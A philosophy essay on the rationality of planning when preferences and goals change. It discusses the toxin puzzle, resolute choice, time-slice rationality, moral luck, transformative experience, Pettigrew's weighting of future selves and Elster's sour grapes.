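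Kavka concludes that we can't intend whatever we like, just as we can't believe whatever we like. He thinks an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act, rather than a silent command you could give yourself at midnight. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it.

On Parfit's approach, it would be rational to acquire the intention if you could, and irrational to drink the toxin afterwards. Gauthier's approach makes the intention easier to acquire. If an act is rational whenever acquiring the disposition behind it made your life go better, drinking is rational, because the intention earned a million dollars and drinking causes only one day's illness. Someone convinced of this at midnight could sincerely intend to drink. But on the version that counts only present benefits, the intention is worthless by the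 afternoon. Anyone who accepted that version would foresee this and would again struggle to form the intention.

Believing one of Gauthier's stronger versions could therefore be worth a million dollars. MacIntosh (2022) lists two principles that help explain why Gauthier would consider this gain relevant. One is that intentions and actions are rational if they come from the correct style of deliberation. The other is that the correct style depends on the aim of rational choice, which is for one's life to go as well as possible.

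Parfit replies that a belief can be useful without being true. Gauthier originally argued that the ordinary theory of self-interest implies that people should adopt his theory. Parfit credits the philosopher Shelly Kagan with the objection that if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's must be false, because the two conflict. If the ordinary theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies. Parfit also imagines a demon who rewards people for believing that a rational agent must be called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie. It might be wise to acquire this belief, but the reward wouldn't make it true.

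### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choosers

People face a milder form of the toxin puzzle whenever they expect their preferences to change before they finish carrying out a plan. Suppose a student has an exam tomorrow. This evening she can stay at home, or go to a party and decide at ten o'clock whether to leave. Her order of preference now is:

- A: go to the party and leave at ten
- B: stay at home
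- C: go to the party and stay until three

She also knows that by ten she will be enjoying herself and will prefer C to A. Verbeek describes three ways of handling a choice like this.

| Type of chooser | What she does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Goes, planning to leave at ten, then follows her new preference | C, the worst by her original order |
| Sophisticated | Predicts that she won't leave, so stays at home | B |
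| Resolute | Goes, and leaves at ten because that was her plan | A, the best by her original order |

Edward McClennen proposed three plausible requirements for planning, and each of these choosers breaks one of them:

- *Dynamic consistency:* a plan that is acceptable at the start should remain acceptable as one carries it out. The myopic student breaks this at ten o'clock.
- *The same outcome in one choice or several:* how many decisions a plan involves shouldn't affect which outcome one aims for. If the sophisticated student could settle the whole evening at once by arranging an unbreakable ten o'clock departure, she would choose A. She ends up with B only because she has to decide twice.
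- *Separability:* at each point one should choose as if facing the remaining options for the first time. Someone with the student's ten o'clock preferences and no earlier plan would stay until three. The resolute student leaves.

McClennen proved that an agent's plans meet all three requirements only if the agent's preferences satisfy the standard conditions of decision theory, which include stability. Any other agent must give up at least one requirement. The argument for giving up separability is that the resolute chooser gets A, while the sophisticated chooser gets only B and the myopic chooser gets C. If a rational procedure is one that succeeds, resolute choice is the most rational of the three.

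McClennen's own claim is narrower than this. According to Verbeek, he considers an outcome best only if the earlier and later selves can agree on it. At ten o'clock the student no longer thinks A is best, so McClennen wouldn't use her case to show that resolute choice is superior. The toxin puzzle may suit his argument better. Even in the afternoon, you would rather be ill with a million dollars than well without it, although you would most like to keep the money and not drink the toxin.

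### Why success doesn't settle the matter

Verbeek thinks the argument for resolute choice rests on too little information, because we know only that the agent prefers A when all three outcomes are available and C when B is no longer available. This doesn't show that A is the best outcome. To decide how such an agent should plan, we have to know why the preference changes, and he gives three examples with different answers.

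One is a person who wants to keep her greatest possible regret as small as she can. Regret here is the difference between what she gets and the most she could have got in the same circumstances. She has no idea which of three events will happen, and her options pay as follows:

| Option | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Greatest regret with A, B and C available | Greatest regret with only A and C |
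|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | $8 | $8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | $9 | Not available |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | $10 | $6 |

For example, if she chooses C and event 1 happens, she gets nothing, whereas B would have paid $10. Once B is no longer an option, the most she could have had is A's $5. So she starts out preferring A, but after turning B down she prefers C. Verbeek thinks she should be resolute and stick to A. She cares about what she could have had, and she could have had B, so she should still consider it after rejecting it.

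Someone considering an addictive drug should be sophisticated. Trying it once and stopping would be the most fun, but the craving would probably be too strong to resist, and most addicts wish they weren't addicted. It is safer never to start. Mark, the boy who expects to lose his dislike of girls, should instead be myopic. Verbeek thinks he should stay at his neighbourhood school and let his preferences change, because that is part of growing up.

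Verbeek concludes that the student's three possible results can't show which way of planning is rational in general, because each way is right for somebody. He accepts that success plays some part in all three verdicts. We recommend abstinence to the potential addict partly because it turns out better than addiction. But we had to know about cravings, regret and maturity before we could say what counted as turning out well.

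David Velleman's more basic objection is that judging rules of choice by their results is circular. If we *choose* a rule because it brings success, we are already using a rule of choice, and we wanted to know whether that rule is right. In the student's case, each method of comparison favours the rule that resembles it. Resolute choice comes out best if she compares whole plans at the start of the evening, but following her present preference comes out best if she compares what she can still do at ten o'clock.

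Velleman also argues that almost any rule can support itself if we are free to define success. A rule of always cooperating, even with people who cheat, succeeds perfectly if success means making an effort to cooperate. He therefore thinks that we find the correct rule by working out what is true, as in science, and that the benefits of adopting a rule are irrelevant to whether it is correct.

Verbeek agrees that we should look for the truth, but hesitates to call the argument from success circular. Its defenders could say that they accept a rule because accepting it brings success, and that they need no further justification. This begs the question only if accepting a rule means believing that it is correct, which they deny. In the toxin puzzle, for example, resolute people win the million because the scanner can tell they are resolute, whether or not drinking the toxin is a good idea. A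 defender of the argument from success counts the million in favour of being resolute, while Velleman would regard it as a bribe.

Verbeek himself argues against the argument by comparing actions with beliefs. Truth is neither necessary nor sufficient for a belief to be rational, as the cases of Vicki in her vat and the owner of the sound ship show. If success is to action what truth is to belief, success is neither necessary nor sufficient for a way of choosing to be rational.

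Gauthier rejects the comparison. He argues that someone in Stalin's Russia might see that believing everything the Communist Party claimed would make life safer, even though the evidence was against those claims. But nobody can see, when acting, that an action will make life go better and still consider it irrational because it won't succeed. Verbeek replies that Gauthier has compared the wrong things, since the loyal party member's safety is a practical benefit, whereas beliefs aim at truth. As with action, people can't recognise that a belief is true and still reject it to follow a method that aims at truth, because any sensible method would take account of what they had recognised.

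On this view, success still matters, but less. People shouldn't go on using a method of choosing once they realise that it leads to failure, just as they shouldn't go on believing something they have found to be false. A method is rational only if the person using it has a justified *belief* that it will succeed, so someone can choose rationally and still fail through bad luck or error.

### Answering for an earlier self

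The next morning, Parfit's man is sober and his family is alive, but he burned his manuscripts while he was drugged. Burning them was crazy, but he had accepted that risk when he took the drug, and the risk was worth taking. If he estimated the risks correctly, the loss was bad luck. If a pharmacist had put a much more dangerous drug in the bottle, the man would have made an error. If he had taken the drug to win a trivial argument, his decision would have been irrational. In each case, we can trace the loss back to the last choice he made while he could still reason.

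This treats the man who drank the drug and the man who woke up as a single agent with a single record. Hedden rejects this in *Time-Slice Rationality*. He thinks we should judge people at each moment, or "time-slice", and that a person's earlier and later selves don't have to agree with each other any more than two different people do. More precisely, he claims that what you ought to believe now doesn't depend directly on what you believed at other times, and that your beliefs about your own past or future opinions should play the same role in your thinking as your beliefs about other people's opinions.

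The obvious objection to doing without a rule about consistency over time comes from cases like Hedden's Fickle Frank, a physicist who changes his mind about quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything new. He seems irrational, while physicists at a conference who hold the same variety of views seem reasonable. Hedden replies that the physicists may disagree because they have different evidence. Frank's evidence stays the same all day, so his belief should too. Likewise, any two physicists with the same evidence should have the same belief. We can therefore criticize Frank without a rule about consistency over time.

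One of Hedden's arguments uses an imaginary machine that scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and creates exact copies in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the original woman, but Hedden says we can work out what each copy should believe from her evidence without settling that question. His other argument is that being rational means thinking sensibly from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present state of mind, so the past matters only through its effects on that state, such as memories.

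Hedden's article is about belief, but *Reasons without Persons*, a review of his later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes a view that also covers actions. The view fits well with the split verdict on Parfit's case, that the man was rational when he took the drug and irrational when he burned his manuscripts. On this view, he has nothing to answer for the next morning, and should treat the ashes as he would if somebody else had started the fire. The view gives less support to resolute choice. At ten o'clock, the student has a reason to follow the plan she made at seven only if something in her mind at ten, such as a wish to be reliable, gives her one.

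Hedden's view also gives a strange result for people who tamper with their own evidence. Suppose Clifford's shipowner had taken a pill to forget the ship's age and repairs, and then looked over its freshly painted hull. His belief that the ship was seaworthy might fit all the evidence he had left, so on Hedden's view it could be rational. We would have to criticize his decision to take the pill instead. That seems right about the belief, but an insurer or a court would still hold him responsible for the voyage, because he deliberately made himself forget.

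The explanation of Frank's fault relies on the claim that the same evidence always supports the same belief. If evidence sometimes allows more than one reasonable opinion, Frank could keep changing his opinion and still hold a reasonable one every time. He could also take a sure loss by buying a rain ticket at breakfast and selling it for less at lunch, although we could find no fault in either bet by itself.

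This problem is worse for plans than for beliefs, because people often have several equally good options. The review of Hedden's book gives the example of a student who wants a bachelor's degree, which requires him to stay with one subject for years. Physics, history, law and music would suit him equally well, and he changes subject every year. After four years he has completed a quarter of each degree. Each choice was reasonable when he made it, and he wasn't unlucky or short of information. His fault seems to be that he didn't stick to anything, which is a fault in how his choices fit together over time.

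*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) makes the related objection that a theory of rationality needs at least one rule that covers more than a single moment, which is to fill in the details of one's partial plans. For instance, someone who has decided to spend the summer in Italy should at some point work out how to get there. It may not be irrational to put this off on any particular day, but it is irrational never to do it.

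In *A Reply to the Synchronist*, the philosopher Abelard Podgorski argues that Hedden's case against rules over time doesn't rule out rules about mental *processes*. Reasoning takes time, so we can't tell whether someone is doing it well by looking at a single moment. A defender of time-slices can accept rules for reasoning if their only purpose is to produce better beliefs at particular moments. But this explanation doesn't help with the student who keeps changing subject, because each of his choices was already acceptable when he made it.

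If these objections are right, a self-revising agent can't excuse every loss by blaming an earlier self. The student's present self didn't choose history last year, but he still has to finish a degree, and he will fail again if each year he treats the previous year's plan as somebody else's.

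## Agents that choose their goals

The student who changed subject every year always wanted a degree, so he clearly failed. It is harder to judge someone who gives up one way of life for another. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a painter who leaves his family in hardship to devote himself to art. Williams loosely modelled the painter on Paul Gauguin. Prospect's *Everyday philosophy* recounts that Gauguin left his wife and five children in 1885 and later moved to the South Seas. Williams's painter feels the force of his family's claims on him, and he cannot know whether he will become a great artist.

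The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* quotes Williams's conclusion that "the only thing that will justify his choice will be success itself", and explains that Williams was asking whether leaving was rational, given the painter's interests. If Williams is right, the painter may have to wait years to learn whether it was.

Williams thought only some failures would prove that the painter had been wrong to go to Tahiti. If an injury on the way stopped him from ever painting again, his family would have suffered for nothing, so he wouldn't be justified. But the injury wouldn't prove that he had been wrong to go, and he would never find out whether he was. Only getting there and painting badly would prove him wrong. Williams called bad luck like the injury extrinsic to the project, and bad luck like the painter's lack of talent intrinsic to it. Intrinsic luck can also depend on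 other people. Tolstoy's Anna Karenina leaves her husband and son for Vronsky. If Vronsky had died in an accident, extrinsic bad luck would have ended her project, but if he had killed himself, the project itself would have failed.

Suppose 100 painters leave their families on the same evidence. Five are injured on the way, 10 produce great work and 85 turn out to be mediocre. Williams would call only the 10 justified, but he would say that only the 85 mediocre painters had been proved wrong. On the coherence view, all 100 were equally rational if they reasoned in the same way from the same beliefs and goals.

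Williams argued that no rule could have justified the painter in advance. A rule that allows great artists to leave doesn't help someone who can't tell whether he is one. A rule for people who are *convinced* they are great artists would reward self-delusion. Williams thought requiring reasonable conviction was no better, and asked whether the painter was supposed to consult professors of art. But a painter can look for evidence in other ways, such as painting every evening for a year and showing the results to other artists. Someone who did this before leaving would have better grounds than someone who didn't, even if both became famous.

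### Luck in results

Thomas Nagel's *Moral Luck*, which began as a reply to Williams, distinguishes four kinds of luck that affect moral judgments: luck in the kind of person one is, in the circumstances one faces, in the earlier causes of one's decisions, and in how one's actions turn out. Nagel's example of the last kind is a driver who neglects to have his brakes checked and kills a child who runs into the road. The driver will blame himself far more than if no child had appeared, although he would have been equally negligent.

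This conflicts with the principle that we can morally assess people only for what depends on factors under their control, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* calls the Control Principle. Nagel finds the principle convincing but doesn't think we can dismiss judgments based on results as passing emotions, because people can work out beforehand how they would judge each possible result. Someone who has left a baby in a running bath knows, while racing upstairs, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have merely been careless if it hasn't. Nagel offers no satisfactory solution to this conflict.

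Nagel also says that some acts are so bad or so risky that "no results can make them all right". To know whether the painter's choice is one of these, we have to assess it without relying on its outcome. Nagel's examples are also mostly about blame. The driver's decision to skip the brake check was just as unreasonable on days when no child ran into the road.

*On Moral Luck*, an essay defending Williams, sets out a simple objection to him. If a justified choice is the best one given all the facts, success can help to justify it, but nobody denies this. If it is the best one given the agent's evidence, success can't justify it, because the reasons that evidence gave the painter don't depend on what happened later. The essay answers that people can justify an action without giving reasons for it. A chess player might justify a terrible move by pointing out that the rules allow it. This is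 a real use of "justify", but it doesn't show that the move was a rational way to try to win.

*Luck and Responsibility According to Bernard Williams* objects to the idea of intrinsic luck. It argues that a success isn't lucky if it results from something internal to the project, and that a failure with an internal cause isn't just unlucky. On this view, a painter who succeeds through talent hasn't been lucky. But he didn't know how talented he was when he left, so his talent can't show that he reasoned well.

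We can describe the painters without making their rationality depend on success. A painter who correctly estimated the dangers of the voyage and was injured had bad luck. One who had good evidence that he was talented, but turned out not to be, made an error. One who dismissed every bad review because he wanted to be a genius was irrational, even if he was a genius.

### The lawyer who might paint

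Williams's painter already wants to paint when he leaves, so he has a fairly stable standard of success. Other people acquire a new standard by making the choice. Suppose a lawyer is thinking of becoming a painter and can predict how her goals would change:

| | Value of practising law | Value of painting |
|---|---|---|
| Her goals now, and later if she stays | 8 | 5 |
| Her goals later if she becomes a painter | 3 | 9 |

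By her present goals, she should stay a lawyer, because she values that life at 8 and a painter's life at 5. But painting is better if each life is judged by the goals she would hold while living it, because she would value her life at 9 as a painter and 8 as a lawyer. If she becomes a painter and everything goes as she predicted, two observers could agree on all the facts about her life and still disagree about whether she succeeded or gave up an 8 for a 5.

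The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, cites research in which police training changed people's values to fit the job better. He became interested in the problem because he had spent years deciding whether to adopt a child and knew that being a parent might change what he cared about.

Comparing the painter's 9 with the lawyer's 8 assumes that both numbers are on the same scale. As Pettigrew explains, utilities are like temperatures, which we can give in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If we subtract 2 from both of the painter's numbers, giving 7 for painting and 1 for law, the new numbers describe her preferences equally well. But 7 is less than 8, so staying in law now looks better. To say that painting would be better for her, we need to be able to compare how much she would care about her life in the two careers. Pettigrew considers several ways of fixing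 a common scale, since his own proposal also needs one.

### Transformative experiences

The lawyer also knows far more about her future than most people do. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices whose results we can't properly imagine. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if people can't know what it is like until they have had it, and personally transformative if it changes what they value. Having a first child can be both. A childless person can't tell what being a parent would be like for them, and may judge it by different values once they find out.

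Paul thinks this undermines the usual advice to imagine each outcome, consider how good it would be, and choose the best. She suggests that people ask instead whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become. Someone could then rationally choose to have a child for the sake of the discovery, without predicting that they would enjoy being a parent.

One response is to treat ignorance of one's future values as an ordinary risk. If the lawyer thinks there is a 60% chance she would come to value painting at 9 and a 40% chance she would value it at only 4, painting has an expected value of 7 (0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4), which is less than the 8 she expects from law. She could base these percentages on the experiences of other lawyers who became artists. Paul objects that choosing a life from statistics about other people is inauthentic. This may be a good reason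 to dislike the method, but it doesn't show that using it would be irrational, especially if the lawyer has no better evidence.

The former lawyers may also be glad they switched only because painting changed their values. Pettigrew discusses a similar worry, raised by Paul and Cass Sunstein, in a paper on "nudges", which steer people towards a choice without forcing them. People who are nudged into a transformative experience may approve of the nudge afterwards only because the experience changed their values. So a hundred contented painters who used to be lawyers are good evidence that the lawyer would be contented too, but much weaker evidence that she is wrong to prefer law now.

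### Past, present and future selves

Pettigrew proposes thinking of a person as a group of past, present and future selves. The present self makes decisions for the whole group, like the chief executive of a company. It should use its own beliefs but give some weight to what the other selves value. The value of each option is then a weighted average of the values the different selves would give it.

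Suppose the lawyer gives her future painter self a weight of w and the rest of her life 1 − w. Painting is worth 5(1 − w) + 9w, or 5 + 4w. Staying in law is worth 8 to all her selves, so she should become a painter only if w is more than three-quarters. If she weights every year of a 40-year career equally, w is the fraction of her career still ahead. The options are then tied when she has 10 years behind her and 30 ahead. She should paint if she has five years behind her and stay in law if she has 20.

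Pettigrew doesn't think people have to weight all their selves equally, because equal weights make it too easy to succeed by changing one's values to suit the world. He calls this the Stoic objection. Suppose someone with a past, a present and a future self lives in an oppressive society, which they value at 2. They could work for reforms and live in a society they value at 4, or learn to love the oppression. With equal weights, learning to love it is better if their future self would value it at more than 8. At 9, for example, the average is (2 + 2 + 9) / 3, or about 4.3, compared with 4 for reform. Pettigrew finds it intolerable that someone should prefer this to improving the society.

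He therefore suggests giving more weight to selves whose values are close to one's present values. He supports this with Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates. The young man signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which only his wife can cancel, and makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks. Years later he has lost his ideals and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse, because in an important sense the older man isn't the person she made the promise to. If the lawyer feels that distant from her future painter self, she will give it much less than three-quarters of the weight and stay in law.

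This approach explains why "I'll be glad I did it" is a poor argument. The lawyer would be glad if she became a painter, since she would then prefer painting by 9 to 3, but she would also be glad if she stayed. Pettigrew gives the more serious example of Deborah, who has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40. If she waits three months, she will have a different child without this risk. She will love whichever child she has and be glad she had it, so her later feelings don't favor either choice. But she now strongly prefers to have a healthy child, so she should wait.

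Later regret can be just as misleading. Suppose one pill makes you value lemon sorbet at 8 and chocolate ice cream at 9, and another makes you value them at −9 and −8. A restaurant offers the first pill with sorbet or the second with ice cream. Both pills make you prefer ice cream to sorbet, so if you choose the sorbet, you will wish you had the ice cream. But the first meal is clearly better, because you will love the sorbet after taking the first pill and hate the ice cream after taking the second.

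One problem with the proposal is that its verdicts can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes, as Pettigrew shows with a decision about adopting a girl. If the only outcomes are adopting her and not adopting her, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If we also distinguish between her being an introvert and an extrovert, adopting scores 0, even though nobody's beliefs or values have changed. Ramsey thought it absurd for a choice to depend on how the options are presented, and this dependence is similar. Pettigrew believes he can solve the problem.

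People's weights can also change over time. The lawyer might pay for art school and then pay again to return to law, ending up worse off than if she had never left. Pettigrew accepts that people with changing weights can be exploited in this way, but he denies that this makes them irrational. He also gives people much freedom in setting their weights, so two lawyers who make the same predictions about themselves could rationally choose different careers.

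### Choosing something to live for

The lawyer wonders which of her goals to follow, but a person can also have too few goals. Many philosophers have thought that reason can't help us choose goals. Bertrand Russell wrote that reason has "nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends". In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) argues that even people who think rationality is only about choosing means should disagree with Russell.

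A final end is something a person pursues for its own sake. Schmidtz describes a teenager who wants a career but doesn't know which one, and decides to become a surgeon. This achieves her goal of settling on a career. He calls such a goal a "maieutic" end, from the Greek for midwifery, because people achieve it by acquiring other ends. Years later, she practises surgery for its own sake. She *chose* surgery because she needed a career, but that isn't why she *pursues* it now. Similarly, a young academic might develop a love of writing to help them get a job, and still want to write after retiring.

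If we justify becoming a surgeon by the need for a career, we can ask what justifies wanting a career. Schmidtz answers that a career can give people something to live for, which strengthens their will to survive, and they need to survive to pursue their ends. He thinks this circle is harmless because each step is a claim about human psychology that could be true or false. However, someone who lived only for revenge might have an equally complete circle. Schmidtz claims only to explain how *choosing* an end can be rational, and doesn't claim that this makes the end good.

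Schmidtz does suggest ways to compare possible ends, such as whether they suit a person's talents and are difficult enough to be interesting. Satisfaction is a less reliable test. A chess grandmaster may find chess supremely important partly because he has lost the ability to care about anything else. By his present standards he couldn't have chosen better, but he might have had more to live for if he had chosen differently. Schmidtz adds that this is hard to judge from outside. For example, the mathematician Paul Erdős had no home, job or hobbies, but he lived to 83 and published about 1,500 papers.

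Sometimes no end is clearly best. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, borrows the example of an immortal who owns a bottle of wine that gets better every day. No day is the best one to drink it, but it is more sensible to choose New Year's Eve than to wait forever. Someone torn between fighting for a cause and staying with a family that needs them may likewise have to pick one. Schmidtz expects such people to grow into their choice, so that an option they picked almost arbitrarily may eventually seem the best. But they might have felt the same about the other option, so the feeling is little evidence that they chose correctly.

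### Sour grapes

People may also change their goals because they failed to achieve them. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to discuss people who unconsciously adjust their desires to what they can get. If an agent could rewrite its goals whenever it liked, it could decide after each failure that it had wanted that result, and anyone who judged it only by its current goals would have to count the failure as a success.

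If the fox really believes the grapes are sour, he is thinking wishfully, like Clifford's shipowner. The height of the branch is no evidence of how they taste. Suppose that before jumping he thinks there is a 20% chance that they are sour and a 50% chance that he will reach them. If he would be 90% sure they were sour after failing, and his belief would still average 20% after succeeding, then he can foresee his belief rising to an average of 55% (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) without good evidence. As with the shipowner, any incoherence is between his earlier and later beliefs, not among those he holds at one time.

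The fox might instead accept that the grapes are sweet but stop wanting them, which is harder to criticise. Pettigrew points out that we have rules for revising beliefs in light of evidence but no similar rules for revising values, at least if what is valuable depends on what people care about. So the fox could lose interest in grapes without breaking any rule of coherence, even one about coherence over time.

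A second fox might reach the grapes, try one and find that he dislikes it. Both foxes would walk away not wanting grapes, and their present beliefs, goals and choices might be alike. We can't tell them apart by coherence alone, because they differ in how they came to their present view. Suppose each fox initially thinks there is a 10% chance that he dislikes grapes, and that a fox who dislikes grapes would spit one out 90% of the time, while a fox who likes them would do so 10% of the time. Spitting one out should then raise the second fox's estimate to 50%. The first fox was equally likely to miss the branch whether or not he likes grapes, so his estimate should stay at 10%.

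Some failures do help people learn what they want. A woman may be 80% sure that she wants to write a novel, but go a month without writing a word. If this would happen to 20% of people who wanted to write one and 80% of people who didn't, she should now be only 50% sure. Williams's distinction also applies here. A painter can learn something about whether he wants to paint from being bored whenever he stands at the easel, but not from injuring his hand.

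Another test is to see what happens when the options change. Elster thought that a preference people had adjusted to their circumstances would tend to reverse when those circumstances changed, while one they had learned from experience would be more likely to last. If somebody lowers the branch and the first fox eats the grapes, he probably wanted them all along. This test isn't conclusive, because people can get so used to going without something that they refuse it when it becomes available.

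Changing goals after a loss can also be sensible. A runner whose injury ends her career might decide to care less about racing and become a coach. Elster contrasts this deliberate change, which he calls character planning, with the fox's unconscious adjustment. Schmidtz could add that the runner needs something new to live for. Even if she succeeds completely as a coach, she still failed to achieve what she wanted as a runner, and she would be deceiving herself if she said she had never cared about winning races.

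### "The utility function is not up for grabs"

LessWrong's *The Utility Function Is Not Up For Grabs* says that the rules of decision theory help people to win but "don't specify what constitutes a win". On this principle, rationality can't tell people what to want unless their goals are inconsistent or they are mistaken about what they want. The first version of the page made an exception only for logically contradictory goals, and editors later added the exception for mistakes.

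Under this principle, strange goals alone don't make someone irrational. A person who wants above all to collect bottle caps can be completely rational. Defenders of a decision theory also can't tell people to want whatever the theory happens to deliver, as Yudkowsky had already insisted in discussing Newcomb's problem. Nor can the fox turn a failed jump into a success by deciding afterwards that he had wanted to stay hungry.

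But the principle doesn't settle whether the lawyer should use her present goals or the ones she would have as a painter. Both sets are consistent, and she isn't mistaken about either. It also doesn't help the teenager choose a career, or help someone with circular preferences decide which one to give up. The principle permits goals to change, so the runner can become a coach.

The exception for mistakes lets the fox say in his defence that he has just realised he never wanted the grapes. This might be true, but to check it we would need evidence besides what he says now, such as what he said before he jumped, how hard he tried, and whether he still looks up at the grapes when he passes. Suppose the lawyer does become a painter, sells nothing for five years, and goes back to law saying she never wanted to be an artist. A diary from her first year of painting would be better evidence of what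 she had wanted than anything she says after giving up.
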